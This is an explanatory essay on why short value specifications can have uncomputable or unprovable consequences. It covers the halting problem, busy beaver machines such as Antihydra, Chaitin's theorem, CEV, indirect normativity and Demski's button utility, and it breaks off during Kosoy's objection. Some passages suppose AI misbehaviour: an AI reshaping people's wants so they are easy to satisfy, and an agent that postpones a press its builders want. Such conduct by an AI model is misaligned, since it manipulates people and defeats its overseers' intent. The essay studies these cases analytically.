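# Limits on knowing what a compact value specification implies

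## Value specifications and three questions about their consequences

A value specification is a finite text or program that fixes which outcomes or behaviours are better than others, or which are permissible. Economists write them as utility functions, engineers build them into the software that trains and steers machines, and companies that develop AI models publish long ones in ordinary prose. Even a specification as short as "never open the safe" can have consequences that neither its author nor the agent, meaning whatever acts under the specification, can work out. Part of the reason comes from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot work out. Its theorems show that no general method can answer certain kinds of questions about programs. In these theorems, the agent is a program that takes inputs and produces actions. How far the theorems apply to a specification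 depends on what one wants to know about it.

### What counts as a value specification

A utility function takes a complete outcome and returns a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A reward function returns a number after each action, and the agent's score is the total over the run. Programmers can write a reward function by hand (for example, one point for each parcel delivered), or they can train a neural network on people's choices between two answers and use its output as the reward.

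A rule about behaviour can be stated without numbers. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper who must decide from a program's code alone whether it may run, under one of three rules. The first rule is that the program must never perform a forbidden operation, the second that it must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it received, and the third that it must eventually answer every request. Each rule can be defined exactly in about a line. For the first, write B(p, t) for "program p performs the forbidden operation within t steps"; then p obeys the rule exactly when B(p, t) is false for every t. The second compares two runs of the same program, so nobody could judge it by watching only one of them.

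Written constitutions are at the other end. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes in prose how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It is 84 pages long, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does the same for that company's models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that includes the document itself and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, so the right verdict on the same reply can depend on who asked for what. A theorem about computation applies to a text like this only after someone has specified how to interpret it, for instance by naming a particular judge whose answer counts. Without that, people can still test models against the text case by case.

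A value specification is compact if it is short to write down, even if it takes a long time to evaluate. For example, "Run this program for 10^100 steps and score the outcome by the last number it prints" fits on one line, but no computer would last long enough to carry it out step by step.

Whether a specification captures what people want is a separate and hard problem. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that reward models, preference data and written principles all shift the difficulty of aligning an AI system into the specification, which may miss the intended goal. Großmann also argues for fixing the target in advance, because otherwise almost any bad result can later be called a departure from what people intended. Even if the target is fixed and everyone is happy with it, we still have to work out what it implies.

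### Verdict, best action, conformity

Suppose a delivery firm's specification is to visit every town on the map once and return to the depot, with shorter round trips preferred. Three different questions about this specification are easy to confuse.

One can ask how good a particular outcome is under the specification. For a given round trip, answering this takes a few additions.

One can ask which action is best. For example, a driver with a map may want the shortest round trip through a set of towns. Thirty towns allow about 4 × 10^30 round trips, counting a route and its reverse as one, so the driver can't add up the length of each and needs a better method. The difficulty is in comparing the routes, since evaluating any one of them is as easy as before.

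Another question is conformity, or whether a program meets the specification. For example, does a route-planning program return a shortest round trip for every possible map? There are infinitely many maps, so a thousand correct answers do not prove that it does.

The three questions don't always get harder in order, as they do in the delivery case. Suppose a utility function gives every outcome the value 1 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and 0 if it is false. The conjecture, which is still open, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, so nobody can say what value the function gives to any outcome. But finding a best action is trivial because all actions are equally good, and for the same reason every agent conforms to the instruction "act as well as possible". This specification is artificial, but it shows that not knowing the values of outcomes doesn't always prevent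 us from choosing a best action or checking whether an agent conforms. Anyone who argues that a specification is "uncomputable" therefore has to make clear which of these tasks they mean.

### What a program can compute

A proof that no program can do something needs a definition of "program" that covers every possible program. The usual definition comes from Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. At every step it reads one square. Its state and the symbol determine what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. Turing's first example uses four states to print 010101 and so on endlessly. He modeled the machine on a person calculating on paper, who can take in only so many symbols at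 a glance and, he argued, has only finitely many relevant states of mind.

A function is computable if some Turing machine, given any input, finishes with the right output. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that this definition covers everything a mechanical procedure could compute. The definition deliberately sets no limit on time or memory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Proving that a function is uncomputable is therefore a very strong result, though a proof that one is computable may have no practical use.

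Turing also described a universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine from its tape and then does what that machine would do. Programs can therefore be inputs to other programs, and both the theory and an automatic checker of agents require this.

Verdicts are often real numbers, such as averages or sums over a long future. Turing called a real number computable if a machine can write out its digits. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, explain why mathematicians have since changed the definition. Suppose one program is printing 0.222..., another is printing 0.777..., and a third has to print the sum. If both patterns continue forever, the third can print 0.999.... But a single larger digit far down either number would push the sum above 1, and a smaller one would pull it below 1, so the third program can never safely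 print even the first digit. Under the modern definition, a real number is computable if a program can produce, for each n, a fraction within 1/2^n of it. Programs that compute two numbers in this sense can always be combined into programs that compute their sum and product.

### Questions with a yes-or-no answer

Conformity is a yes-or-no question. A family of such questions is decidable if one program always finishes and answers every question in the family correctly, and otherwise it is undecidable. A family is semi-decidable if some program answers yes whenever that is correct, never answers yes wrongly, and may run for ever when the answer is no. Pérez-Acle calls such families "confirmable" and describes them equivalently as those in which every yes has a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a program can check in finite time. For example, the certificate that a program opens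 the safe is the number of steps after which it does so. We can check it by running the program for that many steps, but a search for a certificate may never end, because there may not be one.

A verifier is a procedure that takes an agent and a specification and checks whether the agent conforms to the specification. It is sound if it never approves an agent that fails to conform, and complete if it never rejects one that does. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. A verifier that runs forever without answering satisfies both definitions, so we must also require that it always finish. (Pérez-Acle uses a stricter sense of "complete", which requires the verifier to eventually confirm every conforming program.) A verifier that is sound, complete and always finishes would decide conformity.

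### The halting problem

In the best-known undecidable family, each question is whether a given program halts on a given input. Suppose a program Halts(p, x) always finished and correctly determined whether program p halts on input x. Then one could write a program q that takes a program p as input, runs Halts(p, p), loops forever if the result is yes, and stops if it is no. If q halts when run on its own text, then Halts returned yes, so q loops forever. If q does not halt, then Halts returned no, so q stops. Both cases are contradictory, so no such program as Halts exists.

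Hamkins and Nenu found neither this proof nor the word "halt" in Turing's 1936 paper, although textbooks usually credit the proof to him. They trace the argument to Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook and the name to Martin Davis's 1958 textbook. Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, also credits Davis with the name. Turing proved that no machine can determine, for an arbitrary machine, whether it ever prints a given symbol, such as 0. This result is more relevant here because "never print 0" can be read as a rule on behaviour, which makes Turing's question one of checking conformity. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the point to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

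Halting is semi-decidable because one can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does. Non-halting is not semi-decidable. If some procedure could confirm every case of non-halting, one could alternate its steps with the program's until either the program halted or the procedure confirmed that it never would. This would decide the halting problem, which is known to be undecidable.

### Families of questions and single questions

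Undecidability is a property of families of questions. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, points out that a single yes-or-no question cannot be undecidable in this sense, because some program outputs the correct answer, even if nobody knows which one. For Goldbach's conjecture, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct, but we don't know which.

Any finite list of questions is also decidable. An appendix to *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a paper on quantum physics, gives the argument. There are 2^n possible lists of yes-or-no answers to n questions, one of those lists is right, and a program that prints it decides the whole family. Only an infinite family can be undecidable. The halting problem therefore cannot show that it is impossible to decide whether one particular agent conforms to one particular specification. In *Superintelligence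 Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) base a pessimistic argument about AI on the halting problem, but they note that the theorem shows only that not every program is predictable in this way, and many programs are.

Decidability can also be useless in practice, even for an infinite family of cases, because it guarantees only that a correct program exists. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (Shiraishi, 2026) gives an example from physics. It considers a square grid of identical quantum particles, with a fixed rule for how neighbours interact, and asks whether some state of the grid gives every interaction its lowest energy at once, however large the grid. For particles with d basic states each, Shiraishi proved that there is a cutoff size L(d) such that if the answer is yes for a grid of that size, it is yes for all sizes. A finite calculation therefore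 settles the question for each fixed d. But Shiraishi also proved that no program can compute a valid L(d) from d, so no general method will find the right procedure for every d.

### Undecidable and unprovable

Logicians also use "undecidable" in a second sense, which applies to single statements. A statement is undecidable in this sense, or independent, if a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute it. Poonen's example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, can neither prove nor refute it if ZFC is consistent.

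Independence is relative to the axioms. Suppose an agent searches through all the proofs of ZFC for a contradiction and opens the safe if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the agent never opens the safe, but ZFC cannot prove this, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove its own consistency. Shiraishi builds a grid of particles on the same principle. If we add the consistency of ZFC as an axiom, the proof that the safe stays shut takes a few lines. Adding axioms does not help with an undecidable family, because no program answers every question in the family correctly, whichever axioms we adopt.

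The two notions are connected. Poonen shows that if a family is undecidable, then any set of axioms that a program can list, and that proves only correct answers about the family, leaves infinitely many of its members unsettled. If only finitely many were unsettled, a program could decide the family by storing the answers for those members in a table and, for any other member, listing theorems until it reached a proof or a refutation.

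If reasonable axioms can neither prove nor refute that an agent obeys a rule of the form "never do X", then the agent obeys it. A violation would happen after some finite number of steps, and writing out those steps would refute the claim that the agent obeys the rule. This argument cannot be used to certify an agent, because showing that the axioms cannot refute the claim requires assuming that they are consistent, which the axioms themselves cannot prove.

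### One agent and one rule

We can still sometimes prove a definite answer for a particular agent and a particular rule. For example, suppose the agent is a program that manages a warehouse. Stock starts at 50 units, and at each step an order for 0 to 10 units arrives. If stock is at least 10 units, the program ships the order. Otherwise, it rejects the order and adds 20 units to stock.

```
stock = 50
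repeat for ever:
    order = next order        (a whole number from 0 to 10)
    if stock >= 10:
        stock = stock - order
    else:
        stock = stock + 20    (the program refuses the order)
```

The value specification is the single sentence "Stock never falls below zero." The inputs are all the infinite sequences of orders customers could send, and the program conforms if the sentence is true after every step of every sequence.

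## Why a short specification can have consequences nobody can work out

The warehouse program conforms to its specification. Stock falls only when there are at least 10 units, and then by at most 10, so it never drops below zero. This proof is easy, but a short program does not guarantee an easy proof. The next program, whose specification is "Never open the safe," is about as short.

```
h = 8
c = 0
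repeat until c = -1:
    if h is even:
        c = c + 2
    else:
        c = c - 1
    h = h + h/2        (rounding h/2 down)
open the safe
```

The values of h begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Each even value raises the counter c by 2, and each odd value lowers it by 1. The program therefore opens the safe only if, at some point, the odd values so far outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Nobody knows whether this ever happens.

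The loop is a translation of Antihydra, a Turing machine with six states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, a page by the volunteers who study such machines, people have followed the loop for 2^38 rounds (about 275 billion), and by then c was above 2^37. If each new value of h were odd or even with equal chance, the probability of c ever falling from there to −1 would be less than 1 in 10^28,000,000,000. But the starting number 8 determines every value of h, and no one has proved that there will never be enough odd values to bring c down to −1.

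### How long a short program can run

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver function, which measures how long a program of a given size can run before it stops. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) defines S(n) as the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with n states and only the symbols 0 and 1 takes before it halts, starting on a tape full of zeros. Machines that run forever are excluded.

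Any n-state machine that starts on a blank tape and is still running after S(n) steps will run forever. If a program could compute S(n), or any larger number, for every n, it could decide which machines halt by running each one for that many steps. No program can decide this for every machine. Starting from a blank tape doesn't make the halting problem easier, because a machine can begin by writing its own input. So no program can compute an upper bound on S(n) for every n.

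For every computable function f, however fast it grows, S(n) is larger than f(n) for all large enough n. For each n, there is a machine that writes n on its tape, computes f(n), counts up to f(n) and halts. Writing n takes about log₂ n states, and the rest takes a number of states k that doesn't depend on n. When n is large enough, log₂ n + k is less than n, so this machine has fewer than n states. It halts after more than f(n) steps, so S(n) is larger than f(n).

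If a program halts, its length limits how long it can run, but we have no general way to find that limit.

For very small machines, people have worked out case by case the largest number of steps a machine can take before halting. The maximum is 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps for machines with one, two, three and four states. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but proving that no other five-state machine halts later took another 35 years. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, explains in *Busy Beaver Updates* that this is hard because every machine still running needs a proof that it will never halt, and there is no systematic method for finding such proofs.

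Blanchard and colleagues had 181,385,789 machines left to analyse after they removed duplicates and irrelevant variants. Programs that each recognise certain kinds of endless behaviour handled almost all of the machines that never halt, but thirteen needed individual proofs. One of these settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have discovered the pattern by running the machine step by step. In 2024 a contributor known as mxdys used Coq, software that checks every step of a proof, to complete the whole argument that S(5) is 47,176,870.

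S(6) is still unknown, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* (November 2026). The best lower bound, which mxdys found in June 2025, can be described with towers of 10s, in which each 10 is the exponent of the one before it. A tower of eight 10s gives a first number, a tower with that many 10s gives a second, and a tower with as many 10s as the second number gives a third. S(6) is larger than the third. The number of unsettled six-state machines fell from 964 on 8 September 2026 to 608 on 30 October, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly research digest, credits much of September's progress to AI solvers. But Antihydra is still unsettled, and nobody can prove the value of S(6) without finding out whether Antihydra halts.

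The table that defines a six-state machine has 12 entries with 25 possibilities each, so it fits into 56 bits, the space a computer uses for seven letters of English text. Even if specifications were limited to that length, there would still be questions about their consequences that nobody can answer.

### A machine that set theory cannot settle

An ordinary proof may yet settle whether Antihydra halts. For some somewhat larger machines, the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle the question unless they contradict themselves. These machines work like the agent that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and opens the safe if it finds one. Researchers have been competing to build one with as few states as possible.

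*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presented a machine with 7,910 states. By August 2025, the smallest known machine of this kind had 432. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record fell four times between 11 and 21 October 2026, to 335, 254, 230 and 215. Researchers used ChatGPT to find two of these machines, and used AI models to write computer-checked proofs for the last three.

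The 215-state machine, by Vladimir Reshetnikov, halts if it finds a proof in ZF that 0 = 1. ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice, which makes no difference to what the axioms can prove about halting. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove the value of S(215), because running the machine for that many steps would in principle show whether it ever halts. The machine's table takes about 524 bytes, as much as a short paragraph of English.

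theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on the social network Mathstodon, passed on news of an even smaller machine, with 192 states, found on 16 November. It does not beat the record for ZF. It looks for a contradiction in New Foundations, a weaker theory that ZF can prove consistent, so ZF can also prove that this machine never halts.

Nobody knows the smallest number of states for which ZF cannot determine the busy beaver value. It is at least 6, because the five-state proof can be carried out in ZF, and at most 215, the current record. Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20.

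### Chaitin's theorem and agents with short axioms

Every agent that proves things from a fixed set of axioms faces a limit similar to ZF's. If a program can list the axioms and every arithmetic statement they prove is true, then there is some n beyond which they cannot prove any value of S(n). In the early 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved a related limit, concerning descriptions.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it, in some chosen programming language. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of around a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than texts of that length. Fewer than one in a thousand texts of a given length can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the text.

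Chaitin's incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that covers basic arithmetic. For each such set, there is a number L such that the axioms cannot prove that any particular text has a complexity greater than L, even though all but finitely many texts do.

Suppose an agent's axioms fit into 10,000 bits and a routine for searching through proofs takes another 10,000. A program can combine the two to search all proofs from the axioms until it finds one that some text has a complexity above one million, meaning that only programs longer than a million bits can print it. The program then prints that text. Specifying the number one million adds only about 20 bits, so the program is about 20,020 bits long. If it ever found such a proof, it would print a text that supposedly needs more than a million bits. The axioms could also be used to prove that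 this program prints the text, which would contradict the first proof. So if the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds.

The agent can toss a coin two million times and be almost certain that the record has a complexity above a million bits, but it can never prove this from its short axioms. The same limit applies to values. Suppose the agent has a two-million-bit handbook of verdicts, and its designers want to know whether some specification of under a million bits would generate the whole handbook. Someone may find such a specification if it exists, but if none exists, the agent cannot prove that from the same axioms.

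Chaitin concluded more broadly that a theorem cannot contain more information than the axioms used to prove it. The logician Michiel van Lambalgen and the philosopher Panu Raatikainen rightly criticised this reading. Short axioms easily prove statements of any complexity, such as "this record of coin tosses is identical to itself". L also depends on the choice of programming language, so it is a poor measure of how much a set of axioms can prove. The theorem limits an agent's ability to prove that a text has no short description, but an agent with short axioms can still derive a great deal else.

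The agent can also adopt more axioms, which may raise L, but then it needs a reason to trust them. The problem also comes up with ordinary-looking programs that don't search for contradictions or compress texts. FrenzyMath's *A Formalization at Large* (2026) describes the Laver function, which can be defined in a few lines of Python. Its values start 0, 1, 2, 4, and the next is too large for any computer to store. Renrui Qi proved that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is not enough to prove that the program finishes on every input. Qi's proof, which FrenzyMath's team has checked by computer, assumes a very strong extra axiom of set theory.

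### When there is no shortcut

Many computations finish eventually but take too long to run, so we have to ask whether there is a quicker way to get the same result.

Sometimes a long computation has a shortcut. The 47,176,870 steps of the five-state busy beaver champion reduce to a simple calculation in which x starts at 0 and changes repeatedly. If x is divisible by 3, it becomes (5x + 18)/3. If it leaves remainder 1, it becomes (5x + 22)/3. If it leaves remainder 2, the calculation stops. The sequence begins 0, 6, 16, 34 and stops at 12,284, and it takes only a few minutes to work through on paper.

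The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that there can't always be a shortcut like this. Take any reasonable time limit t(n), such as n³ or 2^n, where n is the length of the input. There is a family of yes-or-no questions that some program can answer within about t(n) steps, and that no program can answer in substantially less time. (For Turing machines with several tapes, "substantially less" means a time that becomes negligible next to t(n)/log t(n) as n grows.)

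The proof resembles the one for the halting problem. Let D be a program that takes another program's text as input, runs that program on that program's own text within a time limit, and then gives the opposite answer. If the time runs out first, D answers no. Suppose some program q always gave the same answers as D but much faster. Given q's text, D would have time to run q to the end and would then give the opposite answer to q's. If q is only much faster on long inputs, we can pad its text with comments until it is long enough. So q cannot exist, and for some inputs no method is much faster than running the computation.

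Like undecidability, this is a result about infinite families of questions, so it does not tell us that any particular computation lacks a shortcut.

Logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett defined in 1988, applies to single texts. In a common version of the definition, a text's depth is the running time of the fastest program that prints it, counting only programs at most s bits longer than the shortest one. The allowance s keeps the result from depending on a saving of a few bits. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A record of coin tosses is also shallow, since its shortest program is little more than the record itself and an instruction to print it. A long table showing which programs halt is deep because a short program can print it, but every program of nearly that length takes an enormous time to do so.

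Suppose a one-page specification fixes the verdicts on a million situations, and the list of verdicts is deep. A fast program can still produce the list, for example by storing all million verdicts in a table. But any program that is fast enough must be more than s bits longer than the shortest description, and the obvious way to get those extra bits is to carry out the long computation first.

### Values as the output of a computation

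Some writers have proposed specifying values this way on purpose. Nobody has managed to write down everything people care about, so these writers suggest writing down a process that would work it out. The verdicts are then whatever the process would produce, even if nobody has run it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued on philosophical grounds that a short specification can have consequences nobody can work out, in a 2008 essay, "Morality as Fixed Computation". An AI that has to give people what they want might do so most easily by changing them to want something easy to provide. If "right" just means "whatever people want at the time", the AI has done nothing wrong by changing them.

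Yudkowsky answered by comparing two calculators. One works out the answer to "What is 2 + 3?" The other works out the answer to "What do I display when someone presses 2 + 3?" The second is correct whatever it displays, even 17, because displaying a number makes it the right answer. But if somebody tampers with the first so that it displays 6, it is wrong, because 2 + 3 is still 5. Yudkowsky argued that moral questions are like the first calculator's question. When people ask what they should do, their question is fixed, so a pill that made everyone approve of murder would change their answers without making murder right.

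On this view, the question is implicit in how human brains weigh considerations and respond to arguments, and nobody has written it down. The answers, which include how people would respond to arguments no one has yet heard, still have to be computed. People compute small parts of them when they think hard about what to do, and a mind with an accurate model of a human brain and much more time could compute more.

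It is unclear, however, what determines the fixed question. We know that a calculator is malfunctioning when it displays 6 because it has a designer, but a brain has no design document that separates the moral question from the errors people make in answering it. Suppose someone has made ten thousand moral judgments. Infinitely many rules fit all of those judgments but disagree about the next case, and some of the ten thousand were presumably mistakes. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised the same problem about addition in 1982, asking what makes it true that a person who has only added smallish numbers meant addition and not some rule that differs for larger ones.

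Defining the right rule as the one a person would settle on after careful reflection still requires a definition of careful reflection, and different definitions may lead to different values. Two people's brains may also contain different questions, and then they could disagree about what is right without either being mistaken. Yudkowsky expected humans to have most of the question in common, but that is a claim about psychology, and the calculator comparison is not evidence for it. The comparison does explain why tampering with people shouldn't count as satisfying their values, but it is not yet a value specification because it doesn't determine the verdicts.

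Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) had already proposed a way to define the reflection. Under this proposal, a powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up together for longer. It should act where those wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

The core of Yudkowsky's proposal for coherent extrapolated volition fits into a short paragraph. Almost everything else has to be computed, including how billions of people would change and which of their wishes would agree. No human could do this, so Yudkowsky left it to the AI, which would have to approximate the result and track its own uncertainty. But the paragraph does not give an algorithm or specify how much more people should know and in what order they should hear the arguments. If the order affects their conclusions,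 the paragraph describes many different computations, and someone has to choose between them. The proposal leaves some of these choices to the extrapolated people, but extrapolating their views about procedures requires a starting procedure.

The proposal is also short only because it can refer to humanity without describing it. An AI surrounded by people can learn what "humanity" refers to by observing them. A self-contained version would have to describe the people, which would make it extremely long.

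Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to fill in the missing mathematics in a 2012 blog post, "A formalization of 'indirect normativity'". The post starts from detailed records of one person's brain or behaviour and models the person as, roughly, the simplest program that fits them. It then places that model in an imagined environment with an unlimited computer and as much time as the simulated person needs to think, consult and run further simulations. At the end, the simulated person outputs a utility function, and the AI's goal is to maximise that function, whatever it turns out to be.

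The records and the definition are written down, so in principle they pick out one exact function. Finding it would mean computing the person's whole deliberation, which no physical computer could do because the definition gives the person unlimited computing power. Even the starting point is a problem, since there is no general method for finding the simplest program that fits some data. Christiano's idea was that the AI could reason about the likely result without running the process, much as people are confident, without a proof, that Antihydra never halts. For example, the AI could conclude that the person would probably not choose a utility function that favours human extinction. It would then have to act on such probabilities, because it would never finish the computation.

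This proposal has the best answer to the objection about picking out the question, because the data and the preference for simplicity determine it, though they might pick out the wrong one. Records of how someone behaves over a few weeks are weak evidence of how that person would think after a million years with an unlimited computer, so programs that fit the records equally well could give very different results. Christiano himself later pointed out that the simplest program that fits the records might describe a whole world of intelligent beings who match the records on purpose, so that they control what the model does next. The definition would still be exact, but the person whose judgment it was supposed to capture would have no control over the result.

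### What a short text is good for

A short specification is easier for people to read and agree on, and they can notice a missing exception more easily in a paragraph than in a thousand pages. But people can agree on a text while expecting different things from it. Two opponents in a moral dispute can both endorse coherent extrapolated volition if each expects further reflection to prove them right. Yudkowsky saw the risk in approving a process without seeing its result, and considered letting one person look at the outcome and veto it before the AI acted.

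A short statement is most useful when someone has already derived the consequence and other people want to check it. The Coq proof of S(5) runs to 27,274 lines, plus another 10,553 that it imports. Blanchard and colleagues put the theorem and the definitions it depends on in a separate 121-line file, and a reader who trusts Coq needs to check only that file to know what they proved. Antihydra's statement is even shorter and is easy to read, but it has no proof yet.

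Long specifications can be easier to apply than short ones. A table that lists a million situations with a verdict for each is tedious to read and probably contains mistakes, but anyone can look up a verdict in seconds. The table has no verdict for a situation it leaves out, whereas a short general rule may well cover that situation without anyone being able to work out what it implies.

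## Computing how good an outcome is

The situations in a table of verdicts all have finite descriptions. But many specifications, such as "Never open the safe", apply to a whole future, which may never end. A program can read only a finite part of an endless future before it gives a verdict.

### Utility functions that a program can evaluate

Suppose we write the future as a history, an infinite sequence with one symbol per day from a finite list. For the safe, 1 could mean that it opens that day and 0 that it stays shut. A utility function on histories is computable if some program, given any history and any margin of error, reads finitely many symbols, prints a fraction within that margin of the history's utility, and stops.

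*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) defines the same thing using bounds. As a program reads more of the history, it keeps a lower and an upper bound on the utility, and both must converge to the true value.

A program can estimate a total of discounted rewards to any desired accuracy from a finite number of days. Suppose an agent earns between 0 and 1 point a day, and each day's points count for 10% less than those of the day before. Everything after the first N days can add at most 10 × 0.9^N to the total. A program that adds up the discounted points from the first 66 days is therefore within 0.01 of the total, whatever happens later.

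### Why distant events can matter only a little

Every computable utility function has a horizon like this. Suppose the program is given a margin of ε, reads the first N symbols of a history, prints a number q and stops. It will also print q for any other history that begins with the same N symbols. Both utilities are within ε of q, so they differ by at most 2ε, whatever happens after day N. Mathematicians call a function continuous if it has such an N for every history and every margin.

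One N is always enough for all histories, even though each history could in principle have a different one. If no single N were enough, then for every N there would be some history on which the program was still reading after N symbols. Since each day has only finitely many possible symbols, we could then build an infinite history, symbol by symbol, on which the program never stops, which contradicts the definition. A program can find such an N by trying all beginnings of length 1, then all of length 2, and so on, until the utility program stops on every beginning of that length. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, apply this result to agents that learn by trial and error.

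A computable utility function on these histories has a highest and a lowest possible value, because there are only finitely many beginnings of length N and each one fixes the utility to within 2ε. This rules out the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins 2^n points for n heads, because the prize has no upper limit however many heads have already come up.

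More importantly, requiring the value function to be computable rules out scoring a history on whether something never happens. Suppose a history gets 1 point if the safe stays shut forever and 0 points otherwise. Opening the safe on day one million then loses as much as opening it today, so no finite horizon is long enough to confirm that a history earns the point. The function would be computable if the penalty for opening the safe on day t shrank to 0.9^t points, but an agent that waited a year would then lose only about 2 × 10^−17 points by opening it. Slower discounting would only delay the day when the penalty becomes negligible.

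Yang and colleagues proved that if a utility function is computable, an agent in an environment with finitely many states can learn a nearly optimal policy with an amount of computation that can be bounded in advance. They had shown in 2022 that there is no such guarantee for goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for rules with words like "always" and "eventually". Several research groups therefore train agents on a discounted stand-in for the rule, but the best policy for the stand-in is guaranteed to be best for the original rule only in a limit that no actual discount rate reaches.

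### The button example

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski gives a simple utility function that no program can evaluate. An agent can press a button on any day. Its utility is 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. We can write a history as a string such as 0001000..., where the 1 marks the day of the press.

Suppose a program could evaluate every history, and we give it the all-zero history with a margin of 1. It must stop after reading some number N of zeros and print a number between −11 and −9. Given a history that begins with N zeros and then a 1, it reads the same N zeros and prints the same number, but the right answer is 10. So no program can evaluate every history, because one that stops on the all-zero history is wrong about some other history, and one that never stops hasn't evaluated the all-zero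 history. After any number of zeros, the lower bound is still −10 and the upper bound is still 10.

Giving the program the agent's source code wouldn't solve this in general, because deciding whether an arbitrary agent ever presses a button is the halting problem again.

We can still approximate the utility from below. A program can print −10 each day until it detects a press, and 10 from then on. These numbers always settle on the right value, but before a press nobody can tell whether they have settled. For "never open the safe", we can approximate the utility from above by printing 1 each day until the safe opens, and 0 from then on.

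One commenter on the essay thought that Demski had chosen a bad description of the world, because only two possibilities matter, a press or no press, and a utility function on two possibilities is trivial to compute. Demski replied that an agent can't observe whether a press ever comes, only whether one comes today. We could also put an extra symbol at the front of each history, 1 if there is ever a press and 0 if there isn't, so that a program could read off the utility at once. But this moves the difficulty from evaluating histories to recognising which sequences are histories. The sequence 1000..., with zeros forever after the first symbol, describes no possible future, because the 1 means that there is a press and the zeros mean that there isn't, and no program can detect this by reading a finite part of the sequence.

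### Giving values to events instead of histories

Demski's answer is that an agent doesn't need to evaluate whole histories. It needs only coherent expectations about events, such as "there is a press before Friday". This approach comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, each event E has a probability P(E) and a value U(E), which is how good the agent expects things to be if E is true. The values are coherent if they agree whenever we split an event into cases:

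U(E) = [P(E and A) × U(E and A) + P(E and not A) × U(E and not A)] / P(E)

In the usual approach, we start with the utility of each complete history and average these to get the value of an event. Here we start with the values of events, and there may be no complete histories, since we can always add more detail to an event.

For the button, suppose the agent gives "never" a probability of 1/2 and a press on day t a probability of 1/2^(t+2), for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The probabilities for the individual days add up to the other 1/2. After n days without a press, the remaining days have a total probability of 1/2^(n+1), and "never" still has 1/2. The chance that a press will come is therefore

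(1/2^(n+1)) / (1/2 + 1/2^(n+1)) = 1/(2^n + 1)

and the expected utility is 20/(2^n + 1) − 10.

| Days without a press | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | −9.98 |

These values are coherent. For instance, at the start there is a 1/4 chance of a press on day 0, worth 10, and a 3/4 chance of no press that day, worth −3.33, which average to 0. Calculating each number takes a few steps of arithmetic, although no program can evaluate the utility function they come from. If the button is never pressed, the expected utility approaches −10, which is the correct value.

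The agent also has no trouble deciding what to do. Pressing today is worth 10 and nothing is worth more, so it presses on day 0. (This makes the table a better model of someone who watches the button than of the agent who controls it, and Demski offers it only to show how the values change with new information.)

However, coherence is a weak requirement. Suppose another agent assigns probability 1/2^(t+1) to a press on day t, so that the probabilities for all days add up to 1 and "never" gets 0. After a thousand days without a press, this agent is still certain that one will come, and its expected utility is still 10. On the all-zero history, its beliefs remain wrong forever even though they are coherent.

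Demski accepts that this can happen. If waiting has some benefit, an agent could put off pressing the button every day while always expecting to press it later, even if it formed its expectations by logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements. Demski regards this as an alignment problem because the agent's builders might strongly object to what it does.

### Kosoy's objection

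Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objected in a review of Demski's essay that the example works only because the probabilities are convenient. Suppose that at the beginning of time somebody picks a program at random by tossing a coin for each bit. No complete program in the programming language is the beginning of a longer one, so it is clear when to stop tossing. The button is then pressed on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps.

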